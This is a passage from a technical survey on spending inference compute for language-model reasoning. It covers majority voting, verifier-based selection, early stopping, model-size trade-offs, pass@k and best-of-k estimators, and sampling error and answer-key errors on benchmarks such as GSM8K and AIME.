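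The scores worked poorly alone but well when combined with a vote. The table gives accuracy with 32 solutions per question. The "penalized average" is Shi and Jin's rule with r replaced by each answer's average score and V set to 1.

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
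| Score-weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Penalized average | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

For the ten kennel solutions with α = 0.5, the answer 147 has an average score of 0.85 and a penalty of 0.38, which leaves 0.47. The answer 56 has an average score of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.29, which leaves 0.21, so the rule returns 147.

On AIME 2025, the combined methods beat the vote by up to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the number of samples, for 2% more compute. The published error margins of about half a point understate the uncertainty in this advantage. They were calculated by redrawing samples from a fixed pool of 128 solutions per question, so they do not account for each AIME having only 30 questions. At 32 samples, the lead over the vote on AIME 2025 is less than one question.

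Montgomery and colleagues also compared the combined methods with Heimdall at equal compute. The combined methods were 6.1 points ahead at 5 × 10^15 FLOPs and 2.5 points ahead at 10^16. At its best setting, two checks per solution, Heimdall overtook them at 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPs, about the compute needed to write 35 solutions. The equivalent figure in Singhi and colleagues' MATH experiment was about a thousand solutions, even though the verifier there only had to beat a plain vote, which is weaker than the combined methods. Montgomery and colleagues' better verifier probably accounts for much of the difference, though their questions were also harder.

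### Stopping at an accepted solution

All these costs assume that the generator writes a fixed number of solutions to every question. Rejection sampling stops at the first accepted solution instead. If the verifier accepts a sample with probability s, the average number of solutions drawn, up to a limit of N, is:

[1 − (1 − s)^N] / s

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and sampling stops at the first accepted solution or at a limit of 64, questions with single-sample accuracies of 90%, 10% and 0.1% need an average of 1.2, 5.6 and 9.9 solutions. Stopping early is as accurate as generating all 64 and picking an accepted one at random. On the hardest question, though, the saving is a doubtful benefit because the accepted answer is nearly always wrong.

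*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) used this idea with a verifier that reads two solutions side by side and rates each from 0 to 10. The generator writes more solutions only if the verifier judges both to be wrong. With solutions from Qwen3-32B, the method reached 77% on AIME 2025 with three quarters of the tokens that majority voting used. Across the paper's tests, it was more accurate than voting when the limit on solutions was low and about as accurate when the limit was high.

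The compute saved on one question can also go to others. Iyengar simulated this on programming-contest problems, with the public tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first program that passed gave about the same success rate with 5–25% less compute. Moving the savings to unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average. The gains were small because no generator ever solved most of the problems, and the tests seldom accepted a wrong program, so there was little to save.

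Stopping early can take longer even when it uses less compute, because the solutions are generated one after another. In Montgomery and colleagues' timings, one solution took 273 seconds and four generated in parallel took 288. Generating those four in sequence would take about 18 minutes. Generating solutions in small batches would save much of the same compute without the long wait.

### One large model or many samples from a small one

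Another way to use compute is to run a larger generator. Llama-3-70B-Instruct has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so one of its solutions takes about as much compute as nine from the smaller model. The ratio varies somewhat with solution length, and Iyengar puts it at 7.8 on MATH and 10.7 on programming contests, based on the average number of tokens each model wrote.

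Brown and colleagues replotted their coverage curves against FLOPs. On GSM8K and MATH, the 8B model had higher coverage than the 70B model at every budget. On MATH, for example, the 8B model's coverage is about 58% with eight samples, by the curve fitted earlier, while the 70B model's is 48% with one. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, the 70B model was almost always the better choice.

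The coverage formula may explain why the result depends on the task. When both models rarely solve a question, nine attempts by the small model are roughly nine times as likely as one to include a correct solution. The large model is therefore the better use of compute only if it is more than nine times as likely as the small model to solve the question in one attempt. That is plausible for difficult programming problems, where the small model may almost never write a working program, but less plausible for school mathematics.

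Higher coverage helps only if the procedure then selects the correct solution. According to Iyengar, majority voting with the 8B model on MATH stays near 43% however many samples it uses, while a single solution from the 70B model is right 48% of the time. On GSM8K, the 8B model's vote over 10,000 samples is right 87% of the time, and one 70B solution is right 93% of the time. So on both benchmarks where the small model has higher coverage at equal compute, one solution from the large model is more accurate than a majority vote over any number of samples from the small one. The MATH difference is only about six problems out of 128.

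A better verifier could reverse this. The 8B model also had higher coverage at equal compute on MiniF2F-MATH, where coverage equals accuracy because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

The same distinction applies to Brown and colleagues' price comparison on software-repair tasks. Five attempts per task by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the tasks for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per task by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But the 29.6% is coverage, measured with the benchmark's own tests. Someone without those tests would still have to choose among the five attempts.

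Mixing two models helps only a little, because models tend to fail on the same questions. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80, and both models succeed less than 5% of the time on the same 38 of the 128 problems. An even mix of the two gained 1.6 points, whereas Iyengar calculates that it would have gained five if their failures were independent.

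### More solutions or longer ones

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before answering, so the length of each solution is another choice. Eight solutions of 16,000 tokens use as many tokens as 32 solutions of 4,000.

Unlike extra samples, longer reasoning can change which answer is most common, and so raise the accuracy at which majority voting levels off. It may not help if the model has already found the answer or keeps following the same mistake.

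Montgomery and colleagues varied the length of the DeepSeek model's reasoning by cutting it off at limits from 0 to 16,384 tokens and making the model answer. On AIME 2024, with 32 solutions per question, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the limit for every selection method they used. Voting combined with scores was more accurate than plain voting at every limit. Because N was always 32, the experiment did not test whether using the same tokens for more solutions would have raised accuracy further. The model dates from early 2025, and the best balance between longer reasoning and more solutions may be different for newer models that reason more efficiently.

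### Adapting the budget to the questions

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to choose the method by difficulty in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*. They tested a PaLM 2 model from Google on MATH, sorted the questions into five groups by how often the model solved them, and found the best strategy for each group on held-out questions. The model did best on easy questions when it revised its first answer several times, and on hard ones when it also tried separate approaches or searched with a step-level verifier. This matched the accuracy of best-of-N with about a quarter of the compute.

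They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, counting the compute used for training as well as for answering questions. With extra sampling and revision, the small model often did better on easy and medium questions, but not on the hardest ones, where it seldom produced a correct solution. The larger model also became a better use of compute as the number of questions grew relative to the amount of training.

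The fourfold saving excludes the compute used to estimate how hard each question is. Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question, far more than they used to answer it. One version of the estimate needed the correct answers, while the other used a verifier's average score instead but took just as many samples. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

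Iyengar's 2026 method, called SPLIT, plans for a whole set of questions instead of judging each one's difficulty. It works as follows:

1. Draw a pilot, usually 32 solutions to each of a set of questions with known answers, and record the verifier's verdicts.
2. Estimate how difficulty varies, how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong solutions, and how strongly errors are correlated.
3. Use the accuracy formulas to predict the result of every affordable combination of generators, solutions and checks.
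4. Choose the combination with the highest prediction and use it on new questions.

Iyengar tested this by planning on half the questions in a benchmark and scoring the plan on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short of the best combination in hindsight, averaged over budgets. A dash means the method did not apply or Iyengar did not test it.

| Method | MATH, simulated verifier | Programming contests, real tests | MATH-500, language-model judges | GPQA, language-model judges |
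|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning from a pilot | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Always use the strongest generator | 12.35 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Use the most accurate generator for its cost | 19.81 | 3.74 | – | – |
| Follow Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 11.95 | – | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Check every solution once | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Check every solution nine times | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Across all settings, planning came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best combination, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. A single check was nearly ideal on MATH-500, where the judges tended to make the same mistakes, but a poor choice on GPQA, where more checks helped.

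Some of the largest losses are a little artificial. The smallest budgets on MATH are too small for even one solution from the 70B model, so a rule that requires that model returns nothing and scores zero, while the planner samples three 8B solutions and scores 36%. Anyone using the rule in practice would switch to a smaller model. Singhi and colleagues also derived their exponents for one generator with a generative verifier, and Iyengar notes that applying them elsewhere tests whether they transfer, not whether the original finding was right.

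The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. Suppose two plans would score 40% and 45%, and it predicts 50% and 55%. Both predictions are ten points too high, but it still picks the better plan. On the programming contests, its largest errors averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points depending on the budget, while the loss from its choices averaged between 0.2 and 1.2 points. Most of the error was common to all the plans, because the pilot questions were easier or harder than the test questions.

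The range of 0.02 to 0.8 points applies when each task uses a suitable version of the planner. On a software-repair benchmark, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every task lost 2.36 points, while a version that let the rates vary lost 0.33. Choosing between the two automatically, using only the pilot, lost 0.56.

The best choice of generator also depends on how each solution's resource use is measured. When resource use was assumed to grow in proportion to model size, always using the strongest generator lost 0.9 points on the programming contests. When it was assumed to grow only with the square root of model size, which may be closer to the waiting time when large models run on more hardware, always using the strongest generator was the best choice and beat the planner by about half a point.

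A pilot also requires questions with known answers that resemble the future questions. Iyengar forecast the coverage of a pool of software-repair systems from a small pilot of the oldest ones, and every forecasting method gave far too low an estimate because the later systems were much stronger. A new generator or verifier therefore requires a new pilot.

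## How the curves are measured on word-problem benchmarks

Researchers usually draw one large pool of solutions to each question, then work out how smaller sets from the same pool would have done. This way they don't need a separate experiment for each point on the accuracy curve. Papers that do this write n for the size of the pool and k for the sample count at one point on the curve, so their pass@k is the same quantity as pass@N.

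### Coverage from one pool

Suppose c of the n solutions to a question are correct, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) justifies it by averaging over subsets of the pool:

1. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k solutions from the pool, and C(n − c, k) of these sets contain only wrong solutions.
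2. The share of sets with at least one correct solution is therefore:

   estimated coverage = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

3. Any k solutions chosen without regard to correctness are k independent draws from the generator. The chance that such a set contains a correct solution is exactly the question's coverage at k, and averaging over all the sets does not change this expected value. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools equals the true coverage.

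If a pool contains five solutions, two of them correct, and k = 2, then three of the ten possible pairs contain only wrong solutions. Estimated coverage is therefore 0.7.

Putting the observed success rate, 2/5, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.64 for k = 2, which is too low. The formula allows a pair to contain the same solution twice, and a wrong solution paired with itself adds no new chance of success. The error can be large when correct solutions are rare. If the true success rate is 0.01 and the pool has 100 solutions, true coverage at 100 samples is 63%, but this method gives 47% on average.

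The binomial coefficients also become enormous. C(10,000, 5,000) has about 3,000 digits. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022) gives an equivalent product with one factor for each correct solution:

estimated coverage = 1 − [1 − k/(n − c + 1)] × … × [1 − k/n]

For the five solutions, this is 1 − (1 − 2/4) × (1 − 2/5), which is again 0.7. If fewer than k solutions in the pool are wrong, every set of k contains a correct one, so the estimate is 1. Coverage for a benchmark is the average of the estimates for its questions.

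### Best-of-k from the same pool

The same idea works for best-of-k once a verifier has scored the pool. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, proposed the estimator while training verifiers for GSM8K and programming problems. Rank the n solutions from highest to lowest score. The solution in position i wins a set of k if the set includes it and takes its other k − 1 members from the n − i solutions ranked below it. This happens in C(n − i, k − 1) sets, so:

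estimated best-of-k accuracy = sum of C(n − i, k − 1) over the correct solutions / C(n, k)

Suppose the five solutions rank as wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong. With k = 2, they win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the ten pairs. The correct ones win 3 + 2 = 5, so best-of-2 accuracy is 0.5. Repeating the calculation for every k gives both curves:

| k | Coverage | Best-of-k accuracy | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
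| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The formula assumes that no two solutions have the same score. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate it with ten solutions and k = 4, but a correct solution and a wrong one in their example both score 0.2. The estimate is 143/210 (68.1%) if the wrong one is listed first, as in the paper, and 149/210 (71.0%) if the correct one is.

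Breaking ties at random gives 69.5%. Replacing the correctness of each tied solution (1 or 0) with the share of its tied group that is correct gives the same result without simulation. Ties matter most for prompted verifiers that give whole-number scores. In the extreme case, if a verifier gives every solution the same score and the data file happens to list the correct solutions first, the formula would make this useless verifier look perfect.

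Majority voting has no comparably short formula, because the winner depends on the counts of all the answers. Brown and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of each size and averaged the results, for voting and for both methods that used a reward model. The bands around their curves show the standard deviation across subsets of one pool. The pool holds 10,000 samples, so at that size there is only one possible subset and the band has zero width, although a new pool could give a different result.

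### Why the last points are unreliable

An unbiased estimate of coverage can still be noisy. When k equals n, the only possible set is the whole pool, so each question contributes a single yes or no. When k is much smaller than n, the estimate averages over many sets with little overlap, which reduces the noise.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, recommends a pool of at least two to four times k solutions. For large k and 128 fixed questions, the worst-case 95% margin of sampling error falls from about 8.7 percentage points with a pool of k solutions to 5.6 with 2k, 3.8 with 4k and 2.4 with 10k.

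Best-of-k relies on even fewer solutions. With a pool of 100 and k = 50, the verifier picks the top-ranked solution in half of all possible sets, and one of the top three in about 88%. In the five-solution example, accuracy falls to zero at k = 5 entirely because of one wrong solution. Neighbouring points also share most of their data, so a smooth decline at the end of a curve is weaker evidence than it looks.

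Hosseini and colleagues drew 128 solutions per question and reported best-of-64, so the sample count stayed well below the pool size. With a pool of 1,000 solutions on GSM8K, their verifier was far ahead of majority voting up to 64 samples, and its lead narrowed slightly at larger counts.

As Kazdan and colleagues point out, the estimator is undefined when k exceeds n, the number of samples in the pool. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimator exists in that case. This is because the expected value of any calculation based on n independent right-or-wrong results is a polynomial of degree at most n in p, the probability that a sample is correct, whereas coverage at k is a polynomial of degree k. Estimates for larger k therefore need an assumption about how p varies between questions, such as the Beta distribution behind the power law of coverage.

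### More samples or more questions

A benchmark average is uncertain for two reasons: the generator might have written different solutions, and the benchmark might have contained different questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two. For M questions with n samples each, the variance of average single-sample accuracy is:

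variance = (τ² + w/n) / M

Here τ² is the variance of p across questions, and w is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the randomness of single attempts. Drawing more samples shrinks only the w/n term, while adding questions shrinks the whole expression. The formula treats the questions as random draws from a larger population, so it does not cover error from an unrepresentative benchmark.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick express the same result as an effective number of samples. They borrow the idea from survey statistics, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten people from different households. If ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions, then:

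effective samples per question = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from the 10,000-sample pools that Brown and colleagues released:

| Benchmark | Generator | ρ | Limit on effective samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.61 | 1.6 |

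For estimating a benchmark average, ten thousand samples of each question are therefore worth about two. The 8B model's single-sample accuracy on GSM8K is 77%. With 128 questions, the 95% margin of error around that figure is:

| Samples per question | Effective samples per question | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±7.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | ±5.3 |
| 100 | 2.1 | ±5.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | ±5.0 |

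The 1.28 million solutions in the last row are about as informative as one solution to each of 272 questions. One solution to each of the 1,319 questions in the full test set would give a margin of ±2.3 points.

This ρ reflects differences in difficulty between questions, which make two attempts at the same question tend to agree. It does not mean that the generator's attempts depend on each other. For estimating p on one question, 10,000 independent samples have an effective sample size of 10,000, and estimating coverage at large k still requires a large pool.

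The same problem is worse for selected-answer accuracy at large N. Once a majority vote has settled, its answer to each question is either right or wrong, and further samples add almost no information about the average. The 8B model's vote was right on 87% of 128 GSM8K questions. The standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 128), or 3.0 points, so the 95% margin is about ±6 points. On a 30-question AIME, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of about ±14 points.

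### Comparing methods on the same questions

Comparisons can be much more precise than these margins suggest. If two methods answer the same questions, a hard question lowers the accuracy of both, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that on MATH-500, the noise from the choice of questions was typically less than half the noise from sampling answers.

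More samples therefore help in comparisons of this kind. Wang gives the example of two models with accuracies near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one sample per problem and no pairing, the models must differ by about 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many samples lowers it to between 2 and 4.

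Selection methods are especially easy to pair because they can all choose from the same solutions. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) fix each pool of solutions before comparing methods, so any difference must come from selection. They also use a bootstrap, redrawing the list of questions at random with replacement and recalculating the results 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these results forms the confidence interval. Between 8 and 16 samples, the selection gap on their 441 hardest problems grew by 8.5 points, with an interval of 6.6 to 10.4. The interval is fairly narrow because the same problems appear at both sample counts.

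Even a paired comparison can be inconclusive on a small benchmark. In the MATH experiment by Singhi and colleagues, checking solutions gave at most about five more correct answers on 128 problems than the best majority vote. McNemar's test uses only the problems on which the two methods differ and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be by chance. The two-sided probability would be 6% if checking corrected five answers and spoiled none, but 30% if it corrected ten and spoiled five. The same pattern across their other models and benchmarks is better evidence than this one difference.

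### Measuring the selection gap

The gap in percentage points shows how many questions a better selection method could still win. It does not show how much of the available improvement a verifier has already delivered. Yue and Qu measure that with a ratio:

share recovered = (selected-answer accuracy − majority-vote accuracy) / (coverage − majority-vote accuracy)

The generator is a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads a formal description of a geometry problem and gives a numerical answer. The table shows the results of a score-weighted vote over 16 solutions.

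| Problems | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Coverage | Selection gap (points) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 hard problems | 42.9% | 53.4% | 79.4% | 25.9 | 28.9% |
| 441 harder problems | 33.6% | 38.0% | 68.9% | 30.9 | 12.5% |

The two gaps are fairly similar, but the verifier recovered more than twice as large a share on the easier set.

The ratio can mislead when coverage changes. If voting scores 40% and a verifier 50%, the verifier recovers half the difference between voting and coverage when coverage is 60%, but only a quarter when coverage is 80%, even though its accuracy is the same. The ratio is also unstable when coverage is close to vote accuracy. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 128 GSM8K questions, the difference is about three questions, so one answer changes the ratio by about a third.

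Yue and Qu also sorted the 441 problems by how many of the 16 solutions were correct, which helps locate the gap:

| Correct solutions among 16 | Accuracy of highest score | Accuracy of weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 67.7% | 75.6% |

A random pick would be right 6.3% of the time with one correct solution and 12.5% with two. Choosing the highest-scored solution is more accurate than a random pick in both cases, while the weighted vote is less accurate than a random pick with one correct solution and hardly better with two. The weighted vote is more accurate overall because it does better on problems with several correct solutions.

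Differences between methods look larger when a paper reports accuracy only on mixed questions, those with both correct and wrong samples. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, the verifier was 1.1 points more accurate than majority vote on the 472 mixed GSM8K questions. Coverage was 94%, so about 58% of the full test set must have had all 32 samples correct. Over the full test set, accuracy is roughly 86% for the verifier and 85% for majority vote, a difference of only 0.4 points before rounding.

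The set of mixed questions also changes with the sample count. A question with p = 0.99 has an 8% chance of being mixed with eight samples and a 28% chance with 32. The points on a curve of accuracy on mixed questions therefore cover different sets of questions, unless the researchers fix the set using the whole pool of samples.

### When the answer key or the grader is wrong

Every quantity on these curves depends on the reference answers. In the GSM8K horse-racing problem, the key gives $3 when the correct answer is $3.50, so a selection method that returned $3.50 would be marked wrong. If any other sample gave $3, the question would still count towards coverage, so a wrong key can create a selection gap even when the method selected the correct answer.

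*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that benchmark errors accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures on most of the datasets studied, though some real failures remained. About 5% of GSM8K questions had errors. At that rate, a random subset of 128 questions would contain about six with errors, more than the four or so that the 70B model's majority vote got wrong.

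GSM8K-Platinum is a revised version of the full GSM8K test set. According to *SWI* (2025), which uses it as a benchmark, the revision corrects wrong labels and removes badly written questions, most of them ambiguous. Rescoring an existing pool of solutions against the corrected labels takes almost no compute because it requires no new sampling.

The grader can also score a solution incorrectly when the answer key is right. For GSM8K, Brown and colleagues' program looks for the answer after a marker of four hash signs, so a solution can count as wrong if it omits the marker or reaches the 512-token limit before giving an answer. Bay and Yearick checked their own grading by comparing it with the correctness labels in the released data.

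Brown and colleagues also checked the test suites that grade programs. For 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, some solutions that the dataset lists as correct failed the tests. On a software-repair benchmark, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another, so the researchers ran those tests 11 times and took the majority result.

Grading errors distort a curve in different ways. If a grader misses 10% of correct solutions at random, coverage at 1,000 samples drops to about what it would be at 900, so the curve barely changes. If the grader always rejects the way the generator writes a particular answer, that question is counted as unsolved at every sample count. Wrongly accepted solutions, like lucky guesses, inflate coverage most at large sample counts.

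Finally, a solution can reach the right answer by invalid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read GSM8K solutions whose answers matched the reference and found over 90% sound, but this does not hold for every kind of problem. Yue and Qu chose one solution with the correct answer for each of 195 geometry problems and had GPT-5.4 judge the derivation without seeing the reference answer. It judged 12 derivations supported by the given facts, 181 unsupported and 2 uncertain.

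That result probably exaggerates the problem. About 12% of the rejections involved facts about the diagram that the text did not fully determine. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, but only eight of these were rejections, so the error rate among rejections could be as high as about 30%. Even then, about two thirds of the 195 solutions would still have invalid reasoning.

### Little room left on GSM8K

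GSM8K can no longer separate strong models. *Clickable claim · C-0013* (Wikiel, 2026), a snapshot from August 2026, lists o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 99.0% each. All three date from 2025, and stronger models have since appeared. At 99% accuracy, the selection gap cannot exceed one percentage point, or about 13 questions on the full test set. The curves for coverage, voting and best-of-N would be flat and nearly identical, and a few faulty labels could account for most of the difference between them.

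A model may score 99% on a test with errors in about 5% of its questions because many of the flawed questions are ambiguous rather than wrongly labelled, so it can still choose the reading that the answer key assumes. Some models may also have seen the answers during training. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard used a new set of similar problems, GSM1k, because of widespread concern about such contamination. Scale AI has marked the leaderboard as deprecated since January 2025.

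Even small generators can score high enough on GSM8K to leave limited room for improvement. After training on GSM8K, the Qwen3-0.6B model in the inverse-reasoning experiment answers 82% of questions correctly with a single sample. Harder competitions leave more room, but an AIME has only 30 questions, so the margins of error are much wider. Several years of competitions, or a few hundred of the harder MATH problems, would be a better compromise for a model that still gets many of those problems wrong.

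### A short protocol

1. Before sampling, fix the generator, prompt, temperature, token limit, questions and grader. Choose thresholds and vote weights on separate questions.
2. Favour more questions over more samples when the goal is a precise average. At 87% accuracy, a margin of ±3 points takes about 480 questions.
3. Draw one pool per question, ideally four times as large as the highest sample count on the plot, and have every selection method use it.
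4. Plot coverage, majority-vote accuracy and selected-answer accuracy at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to a quarter of the pool. A pool of 256 supports points up to 64. Mark any later points as less certain, and do not extend the selected-answer curve beyond the data, since early accuracy does not fix later accuracy.
5. Plot the same results against total compute, including the compute for checking.
6. Report single-sample accuracy, the number of questions, the number with both correct and wrong samples, and the rules for tied scores and unreadable answers.
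7. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. For a comparison of two methods, resample the differences between them on each question.
8. Read a sample of the solutions by hand, starting with questions where a correct answer is rare or the selected answer disagrees with the key. Release the solutions, scores and grades so that others can rescore them when someone corrects the key.
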